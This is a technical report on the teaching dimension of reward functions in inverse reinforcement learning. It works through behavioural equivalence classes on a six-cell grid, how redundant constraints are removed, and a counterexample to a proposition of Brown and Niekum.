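# The teaching dimension of reward functions and the smallest sets of demonstrations that teach them

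## Background on rewards, demonstrations and teaching dimension

The teaching dimension of a reward function is the smallest number of demonstrations from which a learner can recover that reward, or another reward that leads to the same behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. The teacher knows these numbers, but the learner sees only what the teacher does in a few situations that the teacher chooses.

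The teaching dimension of reward functions draws on computational learning theory and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Computational learning theory studies mathematically how many examples a learning procedure needs, and researchers in the field defined teaching dimension around 1990 for rules that sort items into two classes. IRL means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of the environment. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out its basic mathematics in 2000. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended the theory of teaching to tasks that unfold over many steps. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then formalized the problem of finding the smallest set of demonstrations. They had practical uses in mind. The size of this set indicates how hard a task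 is to teach, and it is a lower bound on the number of questions a learner must ask when it picks its own. The set can also guide people who train robots, and robots that have to make their aims clear to people.

### Markov decision processes and a six-cell grid

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state, which is why the process is called "Markov". An MDP also has a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less.

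Brown and Niekum illustrate their method on a grid of two rows and three columns. Each cell is a state, and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move off the grid leaves the agent where it is. The top-left cell is terminal, so the episode ends there. The top-middle cell is grey, and all the others, including the terminal one, are white. The discount factor is 0.9. Let the true reward be −1 for a white cell and −3 for the grey one. The agent collects the reward of each cell it occupies, and the terminal cell's −1 counts once, on arrival.

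A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects, with the first reward counted in full, the next multiplied by γ, the one after by γ², and so on. An optimal policy has the highest return possible in the MDP. The value of a state is the return from that state onwards.

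The interesting start is the top-right cell. The short way to the terminal cell runs left through the grey cell and visits three cells, for a return of −1 − 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 1 = −4.51. The long way goes down, left, left and up. It visits five white cells, for a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) = −4.0951. The detour wins, by about 0.41. From every other cell the best path is the shortest one, and the optimal policy looks like this, with the value of each cell after its colour and best action:

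| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | white, terminal; −1 | grey, go left; −3.9 | white, go down; −4.0951 |
| Bottom row | white, go up; −1.9 | white, go left; −2.71 | white, go left; −3.439 |

The Q-value of an action in a state is the return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. In symbols, Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ E[V(s′)], where V is the value and s′ the next state. In the top-right cell, going down has a Q-value of −4.0951 and going left −4.51. Going up or right leaves the agent in place and has a Q-value of −4.6856. An action is optimal in a state when no other action there has a higher Q-value.

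Most work on teaching rewards assumes a linear reward, a weighted sum of known features R(s) = w·φ(s). The list of numbers φ(s) describes the state, and w is the list of weights the learner has to discover. In the grid, φ is (1, 0) for a white cell and (0, 1) for the grey one, and the true w is (−1, −3). Brown and Niekum argue that linearity restricts little, since a feature can be any function of the state. That holds as long as the features are the right ones, because no set of demonstrations can teach a preference about something the features leave out.

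Because the reward is linear in the features, the return of a policy is w·μ, where μ, the discounted feature counts, is the expected discounted total of each feature (reinforcement learning researchers also call these successor features). From the top-right cell, the path round the grey cell has μ = (4.0951, 0), and the path through it has μ = (1.81, 0.9). Taking the dot product of each with w = (−1, −3) gives the two returns above. The counts depend on the environment and the path, and only the weights depend on what the teacher wants, so if the weights change, the new returns can be computed from the same counts.

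### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward that would account for observed behaviour. The learner could simply copy the teacher's actions, but a reward also lets it work out what to do in states the teacher never visited.

If the teacher acts optimally and takes action a in state s, then a must be at least as good there as every alternative b, so Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b). With a linear reward, each such comparison is an inequality on the weights, known as a half-space constraint. A learner that watches the teacher go down from the top-right cell learns that the long white path is at least as good as the short one through the grey, but not by how much. It also cannot learn the scale of the reward, because doubling the weights to (−2, −6)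 doubles every return in the grid and changes no choice. Any optimal policy is optimal under infinitely many rewards, so Brown and Niekum do not ask the learner to find the teacher's own weights.

A demonstration can be a single state-action pair, meaning a state and the action the teacher takes in it, or a whole trajectory of such pairs. The path round the grey cell is one trajectory but four state-action pairs, so it counts as either one demonstration or four.

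Demonstrations also differ a great deal in how much they reveal. Cakmak and Lopes give the example of a road map on which an agent should reach a target and prefers roads through shaded green areas. From one starting point, the teacher chooses the shaded road over another, which reveals the preference. From a second, the route reveals nothing, and from a third, the learner can infer only something about the lengths of the roads. All of these demonstrations are optimal, so a teacher who behaves optimally may still teach slowly if the starting points are poorly chosen.

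### The origin of teaching dimension

Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns introduced the term at a conference in 1991, and the journal version of their paper appeared in 1995. In the report between the two, Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, dealt with concepts, which are yes-or-no rules over some set of instances. A concept class is the collection of rules that the learner regards as possible. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled instances that fits this concept and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a class C is then

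TD(C) = the maximum, over all concepts c in C, of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c.

Goldman and Kearns take the maximum over targets because they wanted one number for a whole class. Work on rewards usually concerns one particular target, and in that work teaching dimension means the size of the smallest teaching set for that target, given a learner and a pool of possible demonstrations.

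Suppose a teacher wants to teach a learner a rectangle on a fine grid of points. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples, so the learner's rectangle must contain the true one. Next to each corner, the teacher shows two negative examples just outside the rectangle, one in each direction, so the learner's rectangle can't extend any further. This takes six examples, or 2 + 2d for a box in d dimensions. Goldman and Kearns prove that no smaller set works, since each face of the box needs its own negative example.

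The learner in this theory can be any consistent learner, meaning one that may settle on any hypothesis the data do not contradict. Goldman and Kearns worried that a teacher and a learner could agree on a code beforehand, such as letting the third instance in the list stand for the third concept. One example would then always be enough, and the measure would be worthless. Requiring the teacher to succeed with every consistent learner rules this out.

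Goldman and Kearns consider a class containing one concept that labels every instance positive and, for each instance, a concept that labels only that instance negative. To teach the all-positive concept, the teacher must show every instance, because omitting any one leaves the concept that labels it negative consistent with the examples. If the all-positive concept is removed from the class, a single example teaches any of the others. How hard a target is to teach therefore depends on the other concepts the learner considers possible as well as on the target.

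Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano arrived at the same framework independently. In *Teachability in Computational Learning* (1990, journal version 1991), a teacher picks a "key", a set of instances that separates the target from every other concept. They call a class teachable by examples if the size of the keys need grow no faster than a polynomial in the length of the instances. They also construct a class, much like the one with the exceptions, that a learner can learn from random examples but that no teacher can teach with a manageable number of examples. For binary strings of up to ten digits, the teacher would have to show all 2,046 non-empty strings. The class can be learnable but not teachable because a learner with random examples may be wrong on a small fraction of cases, while a taught learner may not be wrong at all.

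### Two examples against ten questions

The advantage of having a teacher is clearest when the learner has to find a threshold on a line. Items are numbers between 0 and 1, and an item is positive if it is at or above a hidden value θ. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) ask how many labelled items a consistent learner needs to locate θ to within 0.001.

With random items, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 to locate θ to within one thousandth. It knows only that θ lies between the highest negative item and the lowest positive one, and n random items leave gaps of about 1/n. An active learner, which chooses the items whose labels it wants, can use binary search. It asks for the label of the midpoint of the remaining interval and discards the half that the label rules out. Each question halves the interval, so the number of questions grows with log₂(1/ε),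 where ε is the precision. A precision of one thousandth takes about 10 questions, and one millionth takes about 20.

A teacher needs only two examples to teach a threshold θ to within any tolerance ε. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) uses θ − ε/2 with a negative label and θ + ε/2 with a positive one. If θ is 0.3 and ε is 0.001, the teacher shows 0.2995 and 0.3005, and every consistent learner must put the threshold between them. Two is the teaching dimension only at a tolerance of ε, since no finite set of examples can single out one real number. If only finitely many thresholds are possible, two neighbouring items identify the threshold exactly.

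An active learner cannot close the gap by asking better questions, because it does not know the answer in advance and so cannot count on a yes-or-no question to remove more than half of the remaining candidates. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, likewise state that when a robot learns a reward from pairwise comparisons, its own queries gain at most one bit per round in expectation, while a teacher who knows the reward can pick a pair that rules out more than half of the candidates. Goldman and Kearns had already proved a general version of the inequality, that a learner must ask at least as many questions as the smallest teaching set has examples. This holds because the questions that identify the target, together with their answers, form a teaching set.

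### Teaching as an optimisation problem

Machine teaching is the general study of how to design training data for a known learner and a known goal. Zhu and colleagues give a form of the problem that Brown and Niekum adopt:

minimise TeachingCost(D), subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε and θ̂ = MachineLearning(D).

The teacher chooses the training set D, and the learner's algorithm turns it into a model θ̂. The teaching risk measures how dissatisfied the teacher is with θ̂, ε is the highest risk the teacher will accept, and the cost is often just the number of items in D. Classical teaching dimension is the special case in which the learner returns the set of all hypotheses that fit D, and the risk is zero if that set contains only the target and infinite otherwise. The smallest feasible D then has exactly the size that Goldman and Kearns defined.

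For rewards, D is a set of demonstrations and the learner runs an IRL algorithm that returns a weight vector ŵ. Brown and Niekum measure the risk by policy loss, which is how much lower the return of the learner's policy is than that of the teacher's policy, under the teacher's reward. This is w*·(μ_π* − μ_π̂), where w* is the true weight vector, π* is the teacher's policy and π̂ is the learner's. In the grid, a learner that starts at the top right and goes through the grey cell has a policy loss of 0.4149 for that start. The cost is the number of state-action pairs or trajectories, and Brown and Niekum note that it could also account for some demonstrations being more dangerous or expensive to give.

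A teacher who already has the weights may still need to teach by demonstration, because she may be unable to pass them to the student directly. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can tell rock types apart but cannot transfer that ability to a student, and so can only choose good specimens to show. They add that some teachers know exactly what behaviour they want but could not write it down as parameters.

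The formulation assumes a teacher that Zhu calls "almost omnipotent", because it knows the target, the learner's hypotheses and how the learner will respond to any data. He flags this as a strong assumption. To teach a reward function, the teacher must know its weights, the environment and the learner's IRL algorithm. An example from Zhu and colleagues shows why the algorithm matters. Suppose the target is the slope of the line y = 2x and the teacher may show one point, at x = 1. A learner that uses ordinary least squares recovers the slope from the point (1, 2). A learner that uses ridge regression, which penalises large slopes, estimates a slope of 1 from that point when the penalty weight is 1, so the teacher must show it (1, 4) instead. A teacher who does not know the penalty weight cannot teach the slope exactly with any finite set. Brown and Niekum's teacher cannot adjust the data in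 this way, because it demonstrates by carrying out the optimal policy and can choose only which demonstrations to show.

A teacher who knows how the learner learns can also sometimes teach with very few examples. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (Bharti, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes a game with six slots, each empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player must take the most valuable diamond, or the rightmost one if several tie. There are 15,624 possible boards, but two are enough to teach the rule, because the learner considers only rules that score a slot by a weighted sum of its position and its diamond's number of edges, and the teacher knows this. This learner copies a policy instead of inferring a reward, but the same reasoning applies to learners that infer rewards.

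A teacher's advantage shrinks when it is wrong about the learner. Mirenzi and Admoni simulated a teacher with perfect knowledge of the learner, and it needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own comparisons. When they had four teachers take turns without seeing what the others had taught, the teachers used rounds on things the learner had already learned, and part of the gain disappeared.

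## Deciding what the learner has to get right

The number of demonstrations a teacher needs depends on what the learner has to get right. Work on teaching rewards uses three standards. Under the exact-reward standard, the learner must end up with the teacher's weight vector w*, so the teacher has to rule out every other vector. Under the same-behaviour standard, the learner may end up with any reward that makes the teacher's policy optimal. The weight vectors of these rewards form the behavioural equivalence class (BEC) of the policy, and the teacher has to rule out only the vectors outside it. Under the policy-loss standard, the learner may behave differently from the teacher, as long as its policy earns at most ε less than the teacher's under the teacher's reward. The teacher then doesn't have to correct mistakes that lose little reward.

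### Why optimal behaviour never reveals the exact reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe the problem of degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The simplest case is positive scaling, as from (−1, −3) to (−2, −6). The all-zero reward is more troublesome because it makes every Q-value zero, so all actions tie and every policy is optimal, including the teacher's. A learner that infers this reward contradicts no demonstration but has no reason to prefer any action.

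Potential shaping is less obvious. People who train reinforcement learning agents often add extra rewards to speed up learning, and some of these additions lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give each state s a number p(s), called its potential, and add γp(s′) − p(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a path through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

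[γp(s₁) − p(s₀)] + γ[γp(s₂) − p(s₁)] + γ²[γp(s₃) − p(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −p(s₀), provided that terminal states have a potential of zero. All paths from s₀ therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the additions must sum to zero around any loop, so that going round in circles earns nothing extra.

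Suppose the grey cell in the grid has a potential of 2 and all the others have 0. A move into the grey cell then adds 1.8 to the reward, and a move out of it subtracts 2. On the short route from the top right, the agent gains 1.8 on its first move and loses 2 on its second. Discounting reduces that loss to 1.8, so the two cancel. The short route still returns −4.51 and the detour still returns −4.0951. Someone who sees only optimal actions therefore couldn't tell the shaped reward from the original.

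A learner that considers only rewards of the form w·φ(s) avoids this particular ambiguity in the grid, because any non-zero potential would make the reward depend on the move as well as the cell. It still can't find w*, because the weights (−1, −3), (−1, −4) and (−1, −100) all lead to the same best action in every cell, although they are not multiples of one another and shaping does not turn one into another. This is consistent with another result of Ng, Harada and Russell, that any change to the reward other than scaling and shaping may alter the optimal policy, because that result assumes nothing more is known about the environment. Here the environment is a single grid with a single detour, and once the grey cell is bad enough that the detour is better, making the cell worse does not change the best actions.

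Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), extended the 1999 result by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies. They also argue that whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. Someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy in the same environment doesn't need to know whether the grey cell is worth −4 or −100.

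Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. A teacher who always acts optimally therefore cannot teach the exact reward, even if she demonstrates the best action in every state, and the teaching dimension under the exact-reward standard is infinite. Cao and colleagues do recover the reward up to a constant, but they need an agent whose choices are partly random and demonstrations that cover two discount factors or sufficiently different environments.

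### What policy loss measures

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can do well without finding the teacher's reward. Its algorithm finishes in a small number of iterations with a policy that performs close to the teacher's, as measured by the teacher's unknown reward. This is possible because the policy loss is w*·(μ_π* − μ_π̂). If the learner's discounted feature counts equal the teacher's, the loss is zero for any w*.

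Suppose the learner in the grid learns the weights (−1, −2). They make the grey cell look better than it is, so the learner goes through it from the top right and loses 0.4149. From every other cell, the learner acts as the teacher does. Its reward is outside the equivalence class, so it fails the same-behaviour standard, but it passes the policy-loss standard if ε is 0.5.

Whether the learner passes also depends on where episodes start, because the formula averages over starting states. If the five non-terminal cells are equally likely, this learner's loss is only 0.083. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), a paper on short tests of whether a robot's policy is optimal under a human's reward, instead requires a loss of at most ε in every state. With ε = 0.1, the learner passes on average but fails under that definition.

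The meaning of ε also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling the teacher's weights doubles every loss. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, fix the scale by considering only non-negative rewards that sum to one over all state-action pairs, and they note that using another scale requires rescaling the permitted loss to match.

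### The gap in Proposition 1

Brown and Niekum define the teaching problem in terms of policy loss but solve it, for ε = 0, by teaching the equivalence class. Under their Proposition 1, any weight vector in the class gives zero policy loss unless its reward is the same in every state. They say this follows directly from the definition of the class.

A weight vector belongs to the class if the teacher's policy is optimal under it, even if other policies are too. But the loss formula is written as if the learner's weights ŵ had only one optimal policy. When several policies are optimal under ŵ, the loss depends on which one the learner picks.

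The grid itself is a counterexample to Proposition 1. The following calculation is original to this report, but the class comes from Brown and Niekum's paper. For the grid, the class consists of all weights (w₀, w₁) with w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, where w₀ is the white weight and w₁ the grey one. The vector (0, −1) satisfies both conditions and is not constant. Under it, white cells give zero reward, so an agent in the top-right cell gets zero whether it takes the detour or bumps into the wall forever. If the learner picks the wall, its feature counts are (10, 0), against (4.0951, 0) for the teacher. The loss is then −1 × (4.0951 − 10) = 5.9049, but Proposition 1 implies that it should be zero.

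The table below gives the loss from the top-right cell for several learners, assuming that each breaks ties in the worst possible way.

| Learner's weights | Position relative to the class | Path from the top right | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −6) | inside | detour | 0 |
| (−1, −2) | outside | through the grey cell | 0.4149 |
| (−1, −2.539) | on the edge | through the grey cell, which ties with the detour | 0.4149 |
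| (0, −1) | on the edge | stays put forever | 5.9049 |
| (0, 0) | on the edge | enters the grey cell and stays there | 23.9049 |

Proposition 1 excludes the all-zero reward but not the two edge cases above it. The learner with (−1, −2) also does much less harm than the one with (0, −1), even though only (0, −1) is in the class.

Brown and Niekum handle ties by assuming that a stochastic optimal policy gives equal probability to all optimal actions, but the proposition still fails under this rule. Under (0, −1), three actions tie in the top-right cell, and two of them leave the agent where it is. The agent wanders among the white cells until it happens to reach the terminal one. The true value of this behaviour from the top right is about −8.78, a loss of about 4.68.

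Brown, Schneider, Niekum and colleagues make the general point with a similar white-and-grey grid. Rewards that give white cells a value of zero are in the set, but some optimal policies under them differ from the teacher's.

How much this matters depends on how the learner picks its weights. The edges take up no area, so a learner that draws weights at random from the class will almost never pick a point on one. Teaching dimension, though, requires the teacher to succeed with every consistent learner, including one that picks weights on an edge. Some practical algorithms also tend to choose weights on edges. Kim and colleagues warn that a linear-programming solver may return a degenerate reward, depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule.

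One of their remedies is to choose the reward that maximises the gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known to be worse. On the grid, this rule isn't enough by itself. If the absolute values of the two weights must add up to one, the class becomes a line segment from (0, −1) to about (−0.283, −0.717), which is a multiple of (−1, −2.539). The gap is linear in the weights, so it is largest at one end of the segment, and both ends leave ties between policies. With a baseline that stays in the top-right cell forever, the rule selects (−0.283, −0.717). With a baseline that goes through the grey cell, it selects (0, −1), the worst choice available.

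### Strict preference or a rule for ties

One fix is for the learner to treat a demonstration of action a as evidence that a is strictly better than every other action in that state, as Bharti and colleagues do. Each inequality then becomes "greater than" instead of "at least". The teacher succeeds only if the right action in every state is strictly best under all the remaining weight vectors, so the learner behaves the same way whichever one it picks. Bharti and colleagues prove their results for learners that copy a policy, but the same change works for rewards. In the grid, it leaves the weights with w₀ < 0 and w₁ < 2.539w₀, which excludes all three edge cases in the table.

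Assuming that the teacher strictly prefers the action she takes fails when she is indifferent between actions. If her own weights were (−1, −2.539), the detour and the short route would be equally good. A learner that saw her go down from the top-right cell would conclude that down is strictly better, and would rule out her actual reward. Brown, Schneider and colleagues avoid this by requiring an optimal action to be strictly better only than the actions that are suboptimal under the true reward. Their standard of success is that every policy optimal for the robot's reward must also be optimal for the human's. This works for a tester who knows the true reward, but a learner that sees one action in a state can't know whether the teacher considers another equally good.

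Staying well away from the edges also helps in practice, since a small numerical error there can change the learner's behaviour. Kim and colleagues propose requiring actions that no demonstrator took to fall short of optimal by a positive margin. In 2000, Ng and Russell similarly proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. If the learner in the grid maximises the smallest gap between the teacher's action and any other, again with weights whose absolute values add up to one, it arrives at about (−0.238, −0.762), a multiple of (−1, −3.2), where the teacher's policy is the only optimal one.

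The other repair is to specify how the learner breaks ties. Proposition 1 becomes true if the learner always chooses the teacher's action among those that tie, but that assumes the learner already knows the teacher's policy. A more realistic rule is to prefer an action that the teacher demonstrated. Suppose the learner has seen the trajectory from the top-right cell and settles on (0, −1). The trajectory shows what to do in all four white cells where the agent can act, so the learner loses nothing when it starts there. The trajectory does not include the grey cell, where the learner may go right instead of left and then take the whole detour, for a loss of 2.7856. The rule is therefore safe only if episodes never start in the grey cell or the teacher demonstrates that cell too.

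Requiring strict preference takes no extra demonstrations if the teacher has a single best action in every state. The strict and non-strict versions of the class then have the same boundaries, so the demonstrations that teach one also teach the other.

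## Computing all the rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Testing directly whether a weight vector belongs to the behavioural equivalence class of the teacher's policy requires solving the MDP for that vector, and there are infinitely many vectors to test. Ng and Russell avoided this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising the whole set of rewards that lead to a given policy. For an environment with finitely many states and actions, a finite list of inequalities describes this set, and one can compute the list from the policy without solving any more MDPs.

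### One inequality for each alternative action

Let μ(s, a) be the discounted feature counts of an agent that takes action a in state s once and follows the teacher's policy π afterwards. With a linear reward, the Q-value of that action is Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a). In the version of the theorem that Brown and Niekum use, π is optimal under the weights w exactly when

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every optimal action a in that state and every alternative b.

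If π is optimal, then Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b), and replacing each Q-value with w·μ gives the inequality. Brown and Niekum's proof consists of this step. The converse takes more work, because each inequality compares π only with an agent that deviates once and then returns to π, whereas optimality means that no policy does better, however often it deviates.

Suppose that all the inequalities hold, and let σ be any other policy. By the inequalities, an agent that follows σ for one step and then π does no better than one that follows π throughout. If the agent instead follows σ for two steps before returning to π, it deviates only once from the state it reaches after its first step, so it does no better than if it had returned to π there. The same reasoning applies to any larger number of steps, so the return never rises as the number of deviations grows. An agent that follows σ forever differs from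 one that follows it for n steps only in the rewards after step n. Discounting multiplies those rewards by γⁿ or less, so the difference shrinks to zero as n grows, and σ can't beat π.

The counts in the inequalities come from the teacher's policy, whichever w is being tested, so the inequalities are linear in w. If the agent instead switched to the best policy for w after its first step, the counts would change with w.

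A state with one optimal action gives |A| − 1 comparisons, where |A| is the number of actions. If all |S| states are like this, there are at most |S|(|A| − 1) constraints, regardless of the number of features. For the 9 × 9 grids with four actions in Brown and Niekum's experiments, the limit is 243. A state with m optimal actions gives up to m(|A| − 1) constraints, because the theorem compares each optimal action with all the others.

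All the constraints have zero on the right-hand side, so the boundary of every half-space passes through the origin. If two vectors satisfy the constraints, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The class is therefore a convex cone with its tip at the origin. In particular, a policy that is optimal under two rewards is also optimal under their sum.

### Feature counts and the matrix form

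The feature counts satisfy a Bellman equation, which expresses the count from one state in terms of the counts from the states that follow:

μ(s) = φ(s) + γ E[μ(s′)], where the policy chooses the action that leads to s′;

μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γ E[μ(s′)], where action a leads to s′.

The equations for the feature counts have the same form as those for values and Q-values, but with a list of numbers in place of a single number. Brown and Niekum point out that the teacher has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem only once, to get π from w. After that, it can find the counts by solving a system of linear equations.

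When the reward depends only on the state, the term φ(s) cancels in the difference μ(s, a) − μ(s, b), and only the counts of the next states remain. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses features of a state and an action together, so the difference has the extra term φ(s, a) − φ(s, b). The theorem holds in both cases.

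The matrix form covers all the states at once. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on the 2000 paper, starts from the same cancellation. The reward R(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the best action is the one with the highest expected value in the next state. Let T_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let T_a be the matrix for always taking action a. If V is the column of state values, the policy is optimal when T_π V ≥ T_a V for every a. The values satisfy V = R + γT_π V, so V = (I − γT_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives

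(T_π − T_a)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

For a linear reward, R = Φw, where Φ has one row of features for each state. The inverse (I − γT_π)⁻¹ exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γT_π + γ²T_π² + …, so each entry is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when starting from another. In the grid, the row for the top-right cell has 1 for the cell itself, then 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561 for the other white cells in the order of the detour, and 0 for the grey cell. Multiplying this row by Φ gives (4.0951, 0), the discounted feature counts for the detour.

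The result depends on how the terminal cell is coded. Its reward counts once, so its row in the transition matrices must be all zeros. If the terminal cell instead leads back to itself, the agent collects white rewards forever from every starting cell, and the counts become (10, 0) for each white cell and (9, 1) for the grey one. All routes through white cells then tie, including walking into a wall forever. The only constraint left is that grey is no better than white, so the class of rewards grows from a narrow wedge to half the plane.

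### The grid in full

With the terminal reward counted once, we can use the Bellman equation to work backwards from the terminal cell and get these counts: (1, 0) for the terminal cell, (0.9, 1) for the grey one, (1.9, 0) for the bottom left, (2.71, 0) for the bottom middle, (3.439, 0) for the bottom right and (4.0951, 0) for the top right. There are at most |S|(|A| − 1) = 18 constraints. The three at the terminal cell are 0 ≥ 0, because no action there leads anywhere, and the other fifteen are below. As before, w₀ is the white weight and w₁ is the grey weight.

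| Cell | Best action | Alternative | μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle (grey) | left | up | (0.09, −0.9) | w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ |
| Top middle (grey) | left | right | (−2.7856, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Top middle (grey) | left | down | (−1.539, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Top right | down | left | (2.2851, −0.9) | w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
| Top right | down | up or right | (−0.5905, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Bottom left | up | left or down | (−0.81, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |
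| Bottom left | up | right | (−1.539, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Bottom middle | left | up | (0.9, −0.9) | w₁ ≤ w₀ |
| Bottom middle | left | right | (−1.3851, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Bottom middle | left | down | (−0.729, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Bottom right | left | up | (−1.2466, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |
| Bottom right | left | down or right | (−0.6561, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |

Twelve of the fifteen constraints are the same, so there are only four different ones. Two of these follow from the others. If w₀ is zero or negative and w₁ is at most 2.539w₀, then w₁ is also at most w₀ and at most 0.1w₀. Brown and Niekum's result for this grid is the pair that remains:

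−w₀ ≥ 0 and 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0.

The constraint −w₀ ≥ 0 means that a white cell must not give a positive reward. If it did, the agent would earn more reward by wandering among the white cells than by ending the episode.

The other constraint means that a grey cell must be at least 2.539 times as bad as a white one. This ratio comes from the choice between the detour and the short route in the top-right cell. Both routes have white cells at steps 0 and 2. The detour also has white cells at steps 1, 3 and 4, with discounts of 0.9, 0.729 and 0.6561, while the short route has a grey cell at step 1, with a discount of 0.9. Dividing the sum of the detour's three discounts by 0.9 gives 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539. Without discounting, the ratio would be 3, and the teacher's weights of −1 and −3 would make the two routes equally good.

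On a plot of w₀ against w₁, the class is a wedge with an angle of about 21.5 degrees, or 6 per cent of all directions. One edge runs from the origin through (0, −1) and the other through (−1, −2.539). Ties between policies on these edges caused the problem with Proposition 1.

### Removing redundant constraints

A constraint is redundant if dropping it leaves the class unchanged. In the grid, one can find the redundant constraints by eye, but larger problems require a computer. If redundant constraints are left in, a teacher may give demonstrations to convey constraints that already follow from others.

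Brown and Niekum test each constraint with a linear program, a problem of finding the highest or lowest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. To test w·n ≥ 0, they remove it and find the lowest value of w·n under the remaining constraints. If that value is 0, the remaining constraints already guarantee w·n ≥ 0, and the tested one can be dropped. If some w satisfies the remaining constraints but has w·n < 0, the tested constraint has to stay. The lowest value is then minus infinity, because the region is a cone and any positive multiple of this w is also allowed.

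In the grid, the constraint w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 fails to survive because

w₀ − w₁ = 1 × (2.539w₀ − w₁) + 1.539 × (−w₀),

and neither term on the right can be negative. To see that 2.539w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0 has to stay, take the weights (−1, −2). They satisfy the other three constraints, but they make 2.539w₀ − w₁ equal to −0.539. These are the weights of the learner that went through the grey cell.

Brown and Niekum first scale every constraint to unit length and remove the duplicates and the all-zero ones, which leaves four linear programs for the grid instead of eighteen. They then go through the list once and delete each redundant constraint as soon as they find it. If duplicates remained, a program that waited until the end to delete would remove all twelve copies of −w₀ ≥ 0, because each is redundant as long as another copy remains. Without that constraint, the resulting class would contain (1, −5),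 under which the best plan is to stay on white cells forever.

### Facets and extreme rays

The remaining constraints are the facets of the class. If the class has an interior, meaning that it contains a small ball of weight vectors, the list of facets is unique apart from the scale of each constraint. Each facet then has its own flat piece of boundary, which is a ray when there are two features and part of a plane when there are three. If a point in the middle of this piece moves slightly outwards, it leaves the class but still satisfies every other constraint, so any list without this facet would describe a larger set. No other half-space could replace the facet, because only one half-space contains the class and has that piece in its boundary.

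Bharti and colleagues use an equivalent description in the space of feature differences. Each constraint w·n ≥ 0 has a vector n, and the sums of these vectors with non-negative coefficients form a cone. A direction in this cone is an extreme ray if no sum of vectors from other directions in the cone can produce it. The extreme rays correspond one to one to the facets of the class, and a constraint is redundant if its vector n isn't on an extreme ray.

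The four directions in the grid are (−1, 0), (0.1, −1), (1, −1) and (2.539, −1), listed in order as they turn from pointing left to pointing right and slightly down. The first and last are the extreme rays, and the other two lie between them. The equation above for w₀ − w₁ also proves that (1, −1) lies inside the cone, with coefficients 1 and 1.539.

Bharti and colleagues' test for an extreme ray is also a linear program. To test a vector x, it minimises w·x while requiring w·x′ ≥ 1 for every other vector x′. The minimum is minus infinity if x is the only vector on an extreme ray, and positive if the other vectors already generate x. For (1, −1) in the grid, the minimum is 2.539, so that vector can be removed. The dual of this program, a companion problem with the same optimal value, solves for the coefficients that build x from the other vectors.

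With two features, there are at most two facets, however many states there are. The diamond game is an example, although its learner compares the features of slots directly, without discounted counts. With five alternatives on each board, the game gives 78,120 inequalities, all of which follow from two extreme rays. One comes from boards where two diamonds tie for the most edges, and it means that a slot further to the right must score higher. The other comes from boards where the best diamond is in the first slot and the last slot holds one with one edge fewer, and it means that an extra edge must outweigh five places to the right.

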